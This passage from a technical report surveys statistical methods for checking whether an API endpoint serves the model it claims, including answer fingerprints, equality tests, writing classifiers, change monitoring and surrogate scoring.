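Accuracy depends mostly on the total number of answers, though new questions help slightly more than repeats. Asking 40 questions once each identified 92.5 percent of models, while asking 20 questions twice each identified 90.7 percent.

The test answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could have made identification easier, but two further tests suggest this made little difference. On a later day, asking 31 questions twice identified 14 models 98 percent of the time. Parikh also queried ten models through another host under random code names and recorded the guesses before looking at the key. All ten guesses were right with the full set of questions, and eight were right with only the 20 best. Because the sample was only ten models, a perfect score is compatible with a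 true accuracy as low as 69 percent.

The choice of score makes a large difference. On the 66 questions that every model answered eight times, 40 single answers identified the right model 92 percent of the time with the likelihood score. Counting how many answers matched each model's favourite was right 76 percent of the time, and Jensen-Shannon distance only 65 percent. This distance compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

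JSD = ½ × sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q/M).

The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. It works poorly here because one answer per question is far too little to estimate the suspect's distribution. It also gives rare answers too little weight. Suppose the suspect answers a question once, and compare two pairs of models. In the first pair, one model never gives that answer and the other gives it one time in eight. In the second, one model gives it half the time and the other three quarters of the time. The difference within the first pair matters 1.6 times as much to the Jensen-Shannon distance as the difference within the second. For the likelihood score from the example above, the ratio is six. The distance's disadvantage shrinks as answers accumulate. With two answers to each of the 40 questions, it was right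 84.6 percent of the time, against 96.9 percent for the likelihood score.

### Single-token verification

Bruckner published an even simpler test in July 2026 and tried it on 165 models. It has 40 probes, made up of ten tasks, such as naming a random number, a favourite colour or a city, each given in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner uses a system prompt to request a one-word answer, limits the output to 16 tokens and turns reasoning off.

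The auditor collects answers to the probes from a trusted endpoint and stores them. To check a suspect endpoint, the auditor picks some of the 40 probes, collects perhaps 15 answers to each and calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance between these answers and the stored ones. The endpoint passes if the average distance is below a threshold.

Bruckner summarises the trade-off between false alarms and missed substitutes with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally common. To measure it, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared each half with the other half and with halves from other models. This gave 165 comparisons of a model with itself and 27,060 comparisons of different models.

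| Probes | Requests at 15 answers each | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Even with all 40 probes, an audit of 100 honest endpoints would wrongly flag about seven at this threshold. Miao and colleagues report much lower error rates with 250 requests, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Bruckner's set of models is ten times as large and probably contains more closely related models. Bruckner also stores much smaller samples, usually 15 answers per probe instead of 1,000, and uses one threshold for every model, even though some models' answers vary more than others'.

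The equal error rate also assumes that the reference answers and the suspect's answers come from the same mix of providers. When Bruckner compared the same model at different providers, the typical distance rose from 0.14 to 0.23. The typical distance between different models was 0.46, so most honest providers would still pass, but the margin is smaller.

The test's main attraction is its low cost. All 326,047 responses cost $34.44, or about $0.21 per model, and a 240-request audit costs from a few hundredths of a cent to a few cents. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because hidden reasoning may change which answers they tend to give. Miao and colleagues use the lowest reasoning setting for such models, and Parikh leaves every model at its default. Any of these choices can work, as long as the auditor treats the reference and suspect models the same way.

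### Random strings and obscure facts

A single request can return more than one choice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents IRIS, a method in which the auditor asks a model for random numbers and for short strings of random digits or bits. A program converts each string into 179 numbers that describe features such as how often each digit appears, which digits follow which, and how long runs of the same digit are. A classifier trained on answers from known models then estimates which model wrote the string. To test whether an endpoint serves the claimed model, the auditor scores how atypical each string is of that model, averages the scores, and flags the endpoint if the average is higher than that of nearly all trusted batches.

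Among 17 models available through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, one string of eight digits identified the right model 68 percent of the time, and 32 strings did so 98 percent of the time. IRIS uses a small pilot on trusted models to set the number of requests in advance, so that an auditor cannot keep sending requests until the result looks suspicious. The same answers also give an estimate of the share of requests that went to a substitute model.

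Fang and colleagues' method, knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF), uses facts so obscure that a model only just knows them or confidently gets them wrong. The auditor asks the claimed model to propose names with numerical values attached, then repeats each question under several settings. The auditor keeps a question only if the model gives the same answer every time. The answer doesn't have to be true, because the aim is to recognise the model.

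Fang and colleagues also tried easier and harder questions. On common facts, other models gave the same answer as the claimed model 78 to 96 percent of the time, so these questions did little to distinguish them. On facts beyond its knowledge, the claimed model repeated its own earlier answer only 39 to 45 percent of the time. On questions of intermediate difficulty, it agreed with itself 84 to 93 percent of the time, and other models agreed with it 44 to 79 percent of the time.

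The claimed model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so the decision rule allows for some disagreement. The auditor runs the finished question set through the trusted endpoint again, counts the changed answers, and calculates a 99 percent upper confidence limit on the rate of change. The suspect fails if its answers disagree significantly more often than that limit. For example, if the trusted endpoint changes 3 of 224 answers, or 1.3 percent, the upper limit is about 4.4 percent. A suspect would then fail only if it disagreed on at least 16 of the 224 questions, or about 7 percent.

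KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with honest endpoints or in 28 later ones, but 44 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. IRIS, a competing method, wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 honest endpoints, though Fang and colleagues had adapted it to their own setup. KBF was also more robust than IRIS to changes in the system prompt and temperature.

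This method costs more than counting favourite numbers. An audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding the cost of finding the questions, which was $7.07 in total for six expensive models.

### Reading the reference's probabilities once

If a trusted endpoint returns log-probabilities, the auditor doesn't need to sample it 1,000 times per probe. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 prompts that ask for a fair or weighted choice between a few digits. One request per prompt to the trusted endpoint gives the probability of each digit. The auditor then sends each prompt 50 times to the suspect endpoint, which only has to return text, and counts how often each digit appears.

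For each prompt, the researchers measure the gap between the two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = sum of θ log(θ/π),

where π is the reference's probability for a digit and θ is the suspect's estimated probability. The result is zero only if the distributions are identical. With just 50 replies, even an honest endpoint will show some gap by chance, so the researchers simulate the average chance gap and subtract it. They then average over the 12 prompts and use further simulations to work out how often an honest endpoint would score as high.

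At DeepSeek's prices in August, the 600 requests to the suspect and the 12 to the reference cost about a third of a cent. Almost all of the saving is in the cost of the reference. Exact reference probabilities would barely reduce the total error. In the earlier example, where the reference gave answer A 70 percent of the time, the estimate of that share from 1,000 reference samples has an error of about 1.5 percentage points, while the estimate from the suspect's 50 samples has an error of about 6.5 points.

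The researchers audited seven endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's own endpoint scored almost exactly zero, while all six third-party endpoints failed, with scores between 0.12 and 0.57. An endpoint could fail without having replaced the model. One of the six openly used 8-bit weights, and any of them could have been running different software or settings.

### Choosing the probes

A good probe is one that the claimed model answers consistently and other models answer differently. Many obvious questions get the same answer from most models. In Ansari's tests, 7 was the favourite number between 1 and 10 in 28 of 33 tuned setups, and 3 was the favourite between 1 and 5 in 30 of them. Answers varied far more for ranges up to 100. A coin flip has only two possible answers, so it can't separate many models however often the auditor repeats it. When IRIS compared six models from the Qwen3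 family, 48 single coin flips didn't separate them reliably, but one longer string often did.

An auditor can also pick questions by experiment. Parikh started with the question that best identified the models, then kept adding whichever one helped most. With two answers to each question, the first ten questions chosen this way identified 81.1 percent of models, compared with 67.5 percent for ten random ones. With 25 questions, the gap shrank to about four points. Parikh chose the questions using half of the answers and measured accuracy on the other half, because using the same answers for both would have overstated the accuracy. When the halves were swapped, only four of the first ten questions stayed the same (a bird, a dessert, a landmark and a reptile). Many questions evidently carry similar information, so an auditor doesn't need any particular set.

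This is useful because a provider that recognises test questions can send only those to the genuine model, just as it can with requests for log-probabilities. The audit would then not test the model that other customers receive. Any fixed, published list of questions has this weakness, and repetition makes the test easier to recognise, since few ordinary customers ask for a random letter 50 times. A provider could also train a cheaper model to copy the expected answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work by Zhang, Li and Wang in which a weaker model learned to pass fingerprint tests this way.

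Auditors have several partial defences. They can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, or spread the requests over time and mix them with ordinary ones. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit, since there are endless ways to ask for a random city. But the wording may affect the answers, so the auditor would also have to send the new version to the trusted endpoint. KBF can generate new facts for every audit, and Fang and colleagues found that it still worked when they rewrote its fill-in-the-blank prompts as ordinary questions.

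None of this helps against a provider that can recognise the type of question. As *Ventor-QTest* points out, a secret list only delays the problem, because the provider sees each question when it arrives and can learn from it. A failed audit is still informative, since a provider gains nothing by making its answers look wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the endpoint answered these questions as the claimed model would. The auditor has to assume that the endpoint treats other requests the same way.

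### The nearest known model or the same model

Parikh's score finds which of a set of known models is nearest to the suspect, while Pearson's test and *Ventor-QTest* check whether the suspect's answers could have come from the same distribution as the reference's. Confusing these two purposes can lead to a false accusation.

A search for the nearest model always returns the closest known model, even if the true model isn't in the set. This may be why LLMmap matched some endpoints sold as GPT-5 to an implausibly small model. The search also tends to miss small changes, because a slightly altered copy of a model is usually still closer to the original than to anything else.

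An equality test has the opposite weakness. It can detect small changes, including harmless ones, and with enough samples it will flag almost any difference. IRIS compared providers serving the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. Parikh's blind test used a different host, and the nearest model was still the right one in all ten cases. The two results are compatible, since two hosts can both run the model they claim and still give measurably different answers. Bruckner's threshold and KBF's upper limit are compromises that allow some difference before an endpoint fails.

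Similar answers don't prove that two models are the same, either. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Parikh and Bruckner each found that its closest match was Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba. In Bruckner's test, the two models' answers differed no more than two halves of one model's answers usually do. Parikh notes that the match doesn't prove that one model came from the other, and that hidden text in front of the question may also have shaped Palmyra's answers.

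An auditor can use both methods on the same replies, first testing whether they match the claimed model and then, if the endpoint fails that test, looking for the nearest alternative. Miao and colleagues do this, using a likelihood score like Parikh's to find the alternative. In simulations with 15 possible substitutes, the score identified the right one 63 percent of the time with one answer per probe, 98 percent with five and 99.9 percent with ten. Real audits will probably be less accurate, because the simulations drew the suspect endpoint's answers from the same stored counts that the score used, and the true substitute was always among the candidates.

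## Comparing longer responses and watching for changes

One-word answers are easy to count, but they cover only a narrow kind of question. An auditor may care more about the ordinary responses that customers pay for, such as summaries or code, and requests for them are harder for a provider to recognise as a test. Two long responses almost never match word for word, so instead of counting identical responses, the auditor can measure how similar they are or train a program to recognise each model's writing. Both methods take many responses. For regular monitoring of one endpoint, an auditor can use much cheaper tests that only look for a change.

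### Measuring the distance between two sets of responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an endpoint's responses with a trusted copy's responses to the same prompts. They need a score for how similar two responses are, which statisticians call a kernel. Their Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, after padding the shorter one. The auditor averages these scores to get the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

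MMD = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the suspect set − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the MMD should be close to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word description of the sea. The reference returns "calm blue water" and "calm blue waves", while the suspect returns "deep cold water" and "deep cold waves". If each word is a token, the two reference responses match in two positions, and so do the two suspect responses. Of the four pairs of a reference response and a suspect response, two match only in the last position and two don't match at all, so the average number of matches is 0.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. A kernel that counted only identical responses as matches would give zero, because no two of the four responses are identical.

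To find out whether 3 is unusually high, the auditor runs a permutation test. This means pooling the responses, splitting them at random into two sets of the original sizes and calculating the MMD again. If one model wrote everything, the real split should look like any other. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as high as the real one. Four responses allow only three splits:

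| One set | Other set | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| calm blue water, calm blue waves (the real split) | deep cold water, deep cold waves | 3 |
| calm blue water, deep cold water | calm blue waves, deep cold waves | 0 |
| calm blue water, deep cold waves | calm blue waves, deep cold water | −3 |

The real split has the highest MMD, but the p-value is 1/3, which is very weak evidence. Four responses on each side would allow 35 splits and a p-value as low as 0.03. Ten on each side would allow 92,378 splits, so the software tries perhaps 1,000 of them at random.

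With the Hamming kernel, the MMD compares only how often each token appears at each position. It equals the sum of the squared differences between the two models' frequencies, taken over every token and position. The test therefore misses differences in how words combine. A model that alternates between "calm water" and "wild waves" has the same frequencies as one that alternates between "calm waves" and "wild water", so the MMD between them is zero. Other kernels suit other data. For example, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools that an AI agent chooses, and counts two choices as similar only if they are identical.

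### The 2024 tests and audit

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia for the model to continue. They collected an average of 10 responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. They replaced five Llama and Mistral models with quantized copies, and with copies that added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit copies from 32-bit originals, but few customers would object to that change.

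The 77.4 percent figure comes from comparing tokens. Endpoints often return only plain text, and different models split text into tokens differently, so an auditor may have to compare responses character by character. Comparing characters lowered the test's power against quantized and watermarked copies. Among 13 models, the test still detected every replacement in every trial, except between members of the Llama family. It detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 75 percent of the time, and between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B 76 percent of the time.

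In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine providers of Llama models. They used a composite null hypothesis, under which an endpoint failed only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints failed. Each test cost at most $0.93. Liang had co-founded one of the providers, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and did not share the results with any provider before publication.

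The outputs of Perplexity's endpoint for Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had replaced the model. The endpoint's responses to a given prompt were unusually alike, which could also happen if it ignored the requested temperature. The audit is now more than two years old, so it doesn't show which providers are reliable today.

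The method did worse in later tests. When Cai and colleagues used it to detect quantized copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, no better than the false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but only when the 8-bit copy answered most requests. When the copy answered 20 percent of them, power fell back to about 5 percent.

Partial substitution is so hard to detect because the MMD squares the differences in frequency. If a fraction π of responses comes from a substitute, each frequency moves only π times as far as it would under full substitution, so the MMD shrinks to π² times its value under full substitution. At 20 percent substitution, it is one twenty-fifth as large.

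It isn't clear why Cai and colleagues found that the test had so little power against full quantization when Gao and colleagues had found it strong against 8-bit copies. An auditor who wants to rule out quantization should first measure the test's power on a quantized copy of the claimed model, because without that measurement a pass is weak evidence that the model isn't quantized.

### Recognising a model by its writing

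Another approach is to train a classifier to predict which model wrote a response. The auditor trains it on responses from each candidate model, then runs it on the suspect responses.

The simplest classifiers count features of the text. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. They fed these counts to a classifier that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. On texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude, it scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed texts and wrong attributions. The texts were about 300 to 500 words long, and McGovern and colleagues caution that shorter ones may not contain enough information.

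More accurate classifiers use an encoder, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best encoder, LLM2vec, identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new responses, and even BERT, a small encoder from 2018, reached 91.1 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words in each response, so much of the evidence is in the choice of words. Changing the temperature made little detectable difference to the responses, which helps an auditor who doesn't know a provider's settings.

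Even models trained almost identically can produce recognisably different text. For *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Suzuki, Ri and Takase trained three models on the same data with the same settings. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. A classifier identified the right model 46 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

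A quantized copy has the original's weights, slightly rounded, and no separate training history, so its outputs follow nearly all the same patterns. That would explain why the classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to spot quantized copies did no better than chance, even though one used LLM2vec, which had been very accurate at telling model families apart.

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) looked for subtler traces of quantization. They ran text from a model's 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions through the 16-bit original and trained a classifier to identify the source from the original's internal activity. Its accuracy stayed just below 40 percent, against 33 percent for guessing. Models trained to judge the text directly were right about 38 percent of the time when given one response. When given a response from each version side by side, they picked out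 the 4-bit one more than 85 percent of the time but still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit ones. An auditor could use this side-by-side comparison only to detect heavy quantization, and would need reference responses to the same prompts.

A classifier that is only modestly accurate on single responses can still identify a model if the auditor collects many responses. If it picks the right one of two models 65 percent of the time, a majority vote over 100 independent responses will be right more than 99 percent of the time. Collecting more responses doesn't help if the classifier is right only 50 percent of the time.

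### How similarity and editing lower accuracy

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much harder the task becomes as the candidates grow more alike and the text loses information. It used 799 prompts and a simple classifier that combined formatting, grammar, word choice and meaning.

| Candidates | Text | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
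| Eight models from different families | As written | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight models from different families | Paraphrased by a language model | 71.9% | 12.5% |
| Eight models from different families | Paraphrased, then stripped of formatting, capitals, punctuation, and opening and closing words | 55.9% | 12.5% |
| Two Llama models (six pairs) | As written | 61.4–72.1% | 50% |
| A model and a smaller one trained to imitate it (three pairs) | As written | 74.6–99.6% | 50% |

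The 81.4 percent is lower than Sun and colleagues' 97.1 percent partly because there were more candidates and far less training data, about 640 responses per model instead of 10,000. Comparing the rows is more informative. Two Llama models were hard to tell apart, but a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one was surprisingly easy to recognise. This is useful because such imitations are tempting substitutes, being cheap to run.

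When the researchers cut the paraphrased and stripped texts to 50 words, accuracy fell to between 22 and 27 percent. The end of a response was more informative than the beginning or middle. A relay could therefore hide much of the evidence by rewriting or shortening responses, although rewriting would cost it money.

An auditor can improve accuracy by choosing prompts that leave the model free to write in its own way. The classifier was right for 95 percent of responses that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36 percent of those that rewrote a text supplied in the prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt also helps. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average of all eight models' responses to a prompt from each response, the accuracy of a classifier based on meaning rose from 66.0 to 83.8 percent. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues could detect quantized copies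 that classifiers miss, since their test also compares responses to the same prompt.

### Watching an endpoint through its log-probabilities

All of these methods need reference responses from a trusted copy of the model. An auditor who has only the endpoint's earlier answers, as when a closed model is available only from its developer, can still watch for changes. The auditor will repeat the test many times, so each run has to use few resources.

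Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that one token of output is enough if the endpoint returns log-probabilities. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The auditor repeats this request, for example 10 times.
2. The auditor averages each token's log-probability over the requests. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the lowest value in that list takes its place.
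3. The auditor does the same at a later date, then calculates the average absolute difference between the earlier and later values.
4. A permutation test shows whether that difference is larger than chance would produce.

The averaging is necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the rounding errors depend on which requests are in the batch. One token is enough because fine-tuning (further training) or quantization usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. The choice of prompt made little difference, so an auditor who suspects that a provider has stored its old reply to "x" can use other short prompts.

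The researchers tested the method on 290 versions of five small open models, each altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
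| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in AUC between the first two methods could be due to chance, so the main advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is that it costs less. Log-probability tracking also reliably detected the removal of 0.1 percent of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing did so only when half were removed. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

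The $0.14 pays for only one request an hour, so collecting 10 new samples takes 10 hours. Collecting 10 new samples every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no way to confirm the changes. Of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

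### Prompts where two tokens tie

Chauvin and colleagues could get log-probabilities from only 23 percent of the 710 endpoints they reached through OpenRouter. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the text of the reply. Its probes are border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

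Suppose tokens A and B each have a probability of 0.300, and a small change to the weights moves them to 0.303 and 0.297. At temperature 1, A's share of the replies that are either A or B rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, and an auditor would need tens of thousands of requests to detect the change. A low temperature magnifies the difference because it raises both probabilities to a high power. A's share becomes 88 percent at T = 0.01. At T = 0.001, an endpoint that used to return A and B about equally often now practically always returns A, so a few requests are enough to detect the change.

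The researchers derive a formula for how much each request reveals about a small change. For two tokens it reduces to

signal per request = p(1 − p) × Δ² / T²

where p is the first token's share of the replies at temperature T, and Δ is the change in the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. In a tie, p is one half at every temperature, so the signal grows without limit as T approaches zero. When one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal disappears. A model that gives "blue" 0.6 and "green" 0.3 will always answer "blue" at a very low temperature, both before and after a small change.

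Models calculate with limited precision and round nearly equal values to the same number, so exact ties between tokens are common, though in theory they should almost never occur. Small fluctuations on the server then determine which of the tied tokens the model outputs.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then chooses five of these and records 50 answers to each as a baseline. At every later check, the auditor sends the five prompts three times each and compares the answer frequencies with the baseline using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

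If a 50–50 tie has collapsed to one answer, this distance is 0.5. If the tie is intact, the distance computed from three answers still averages 0.25 by chance, and a quarter of the time all three answers are the same, which looks just like a collapse. The auditor therefore averages over five prompts. If nothing has changed, the probability that all five look collapsed is about one in a thousand.

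B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open models, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. A temperature-0 version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 at a cost of $67, about 30 times as much. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 after one step of fine-tuning.

The method doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers found border inputs on 73 to 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning tokens. The method also fails when an endpoint hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token. Border inputs for one model are no more likely than other prompts to work for a different one, so the auditor has to search again for each model. The search and baseline cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

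Eight of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change during 23 days of daily checks. One of these changes was a substitution that Together AI had announced in its public change log. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

### What an alarm means

Frequent checks produce frequent false alarms unless the auditor corrects for repeated testing. Hourly tests with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged endpoint about 438 times a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard solution, treating the monitoring as one continuing test. The auditor keeps a running score and raises an alarm when the score first passes a limit. A higher limit reduces false alarms but makes the auditor slower to notice a real change.

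An auditor can keep such a score with e-values, which are numbers that average at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. If this holds for each new e-value regardless of the earlier ones, the auditor can multiply them and raise an alarm when the product reaches 20. The probability of a false alarm is then at most 5 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values in a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours. In the paper's tests, the system detected an 8-bit copy at the first check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, because each check added only a little evidence.

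An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. In December 2025, the system flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Some endpoints are unstable all the time. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, raised an alarm, while checks of Moonshot's own endpoint raised none. A provider that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware could trigger such alarms without changing the model.

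The absence of an alarm is also ambiguous. If an endpoint has served the same substitute model since the first check, monitoring will never raise an alarm, because the baseline came from the substitute. The auditor therefore has to test which model is answering before recording the baseline, for example by counting short answers, and repeat that test after every alarm.

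## Scoring responses with a smaller model

An auditor who can't run the claimed model can still run a smaller one and measure how predictable each response is to it. The simplest way to do this has three steps:

1. The auditor collects responses from a trusted endpoint for the claimed model, feeds them to the surrogate and records the probability it gives to each token.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and scores its responses in the same way.
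3. The auditor averages the scores in each set and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce, for example with a permutation test.

The trusted responses are necessary because the surrogate's probabilities alone don't show how predictable the claimed model's text should be. The method can still fail, because different models can write text that is equally predictable to the surrogate.

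### What the average measures

Each token's score is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6 nats.

Call the model that wrote the text the source. Suppose it gives token x a probability of p(x), while the surrogate gives it s(x). Token x turns up a fraction p(x) of the time, so the average surprisal is

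−Σ p(x) log s(x).

Since log s(x) equals log p(x) − log[p(x)/s(x)], this splits into two parts:

average surprisal = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log[p(x)/s(x)]

= H(P) + KL(P‖S).

H(P) is the source's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are. KL(P‖S) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the source from the surrogate, which measures how much their probabilities differ.

In a real response, these probabilities change with every token. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, proved that the average surprisal of a long text still approaches the average of this sum over its tokens. The probability of a deviation of any given size falls exponentially as the text gets longer. Their guarantee is too cautious for planning an audit, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it requires millions of tokens of text to ensure a deviation of at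 most 0.1 nats with 95 percent probability. In their experiments on detecting machine-written text, however, accuracy mostly levelled off after 30 to 150 tokens.

If a substitute with distribution Q answers in place of the claimed model P, the average changes by

gap = [H(Q) + KL(Q‖S)] − [H(P) + KL(P‖S)].

This formula does not guarantee a positive gap. A substitute may be further from the surrogate than the claimed model is but also produce more predictable text, and the two differences can cancel.

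### A gap that vanishes or reverses

The colour example shows how this happens. The claimed model answers "blue", "green" and "red" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A substitute swaps the probabilities of "green" and "red". The table shows the average surprisal of each model's answers, in nats per token, under three scorers.

| Scorer | Claimed model's answers | Substitute's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
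| Claimed model (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.898 | 1.118 | +0.220 |
| Surrogate (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0 |
| Surrogate (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 1.019 | 0.938 | −0.081 |

The surrogate in the second row assigns "green" and "red" the same surprisal, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the score. Collecting more answers doesn't help detect the change, because the difference in surprisal is exactly zero.

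The claimed model does much better as a scorer. The standard deviation of its scores is 0.562 nats for its own answers and 0.802 for the substitute's. A one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 90 percent power therefore needs about

n = [(1.645 × 0.562 + 1.282 × 0.802) / 0.220]² ≈ 79

independent tokens. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that a normal distribution exceeds 5 and 10 percent of the time.

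The surrogate in the third row gives a gap with the wrong sign, so the substitute's answers look more typical than the claimed model's. An auditor who flags only unusually high surprisal would miss this substitute. A two-sided test, which flags a change in either direction, would catch it with about 228 tokens if the auditor already knows the normal average precisely. Scoring with the claimed model itself takes about 94 tokens for the same test.

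Temperature can also hide a substitution, even when the claimed model does the scoring. The substitute's answers average 0.876 nats at a temperature of 0.5, almost the same as the claimed model's 0.898 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the claimed model's temperature to 0.5 would bring its average to 0.685, a change about as large as the one the substitute causes at a temperature of 1. The average alone can't distinguish a change of model from a change of temperature, so the auditor has to fix the temperature or look at more than the average.

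### Detecting machine-written text

Most published tests of surrogates involve detecting whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Small models can be surprisingly good at this. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) used 23 models with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters to detect text from 15 models. They compared the probability of each text with the probabilities of slightly reworded versions, since rewording usually lowers the probability of machine-written text more than that of human-written text.

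The smallest model in Meta's OPT series, with 125 million parameters, detected text from ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.81. OPT-6.7B, more than 50 times as large, reached only 0.58, and GPT-J-6B reached 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. On average, the 125-million-parameter model came within 0.07 of the AUC that models achieved when detecting their own text. Half-trained models did better than the same models at the end of training.

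These tests can require scoring a hundred or more reworded versions of each text. *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reduces the scoring with a different kind of surrogate, a statistical model that estimates most of the scores from a few real ones. On news text from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this method reached an AUC of 0.864 with three real scores, while the older method reached 0.707 with 200. The auditor still needs those few scores from the source model or a stand-in for it.

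A surrogate's scores also depend heavily on how the source model chose its tokens. Radvand and colleagues tested a surrogate with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 6 million texts. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it detected 96.4 percent of texts from closed chat models that always chose the most likely token, but only 70.2 percent when the same models drew tokens at random. Across all the models, replacing words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 82.5 to 48.6 percent.

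Scores with the wrong sign also occur in practice. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT, a common detection score, on a benchmark that includes paraphrased and altered texts. The score's AUC was 0.300 on text from Claude Instant, an older Anthropic model, so the human text looked more machine-like than the model's text in about 70 percent of comparisons.

### From detecting machines to identifying models

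To detect machine-written text, a surrogate should give similar scores to text from all models and different scores to text from people. An auditor checking whether one model was substituted for another instead needs a surrogate that gives different scores to text from the two models.

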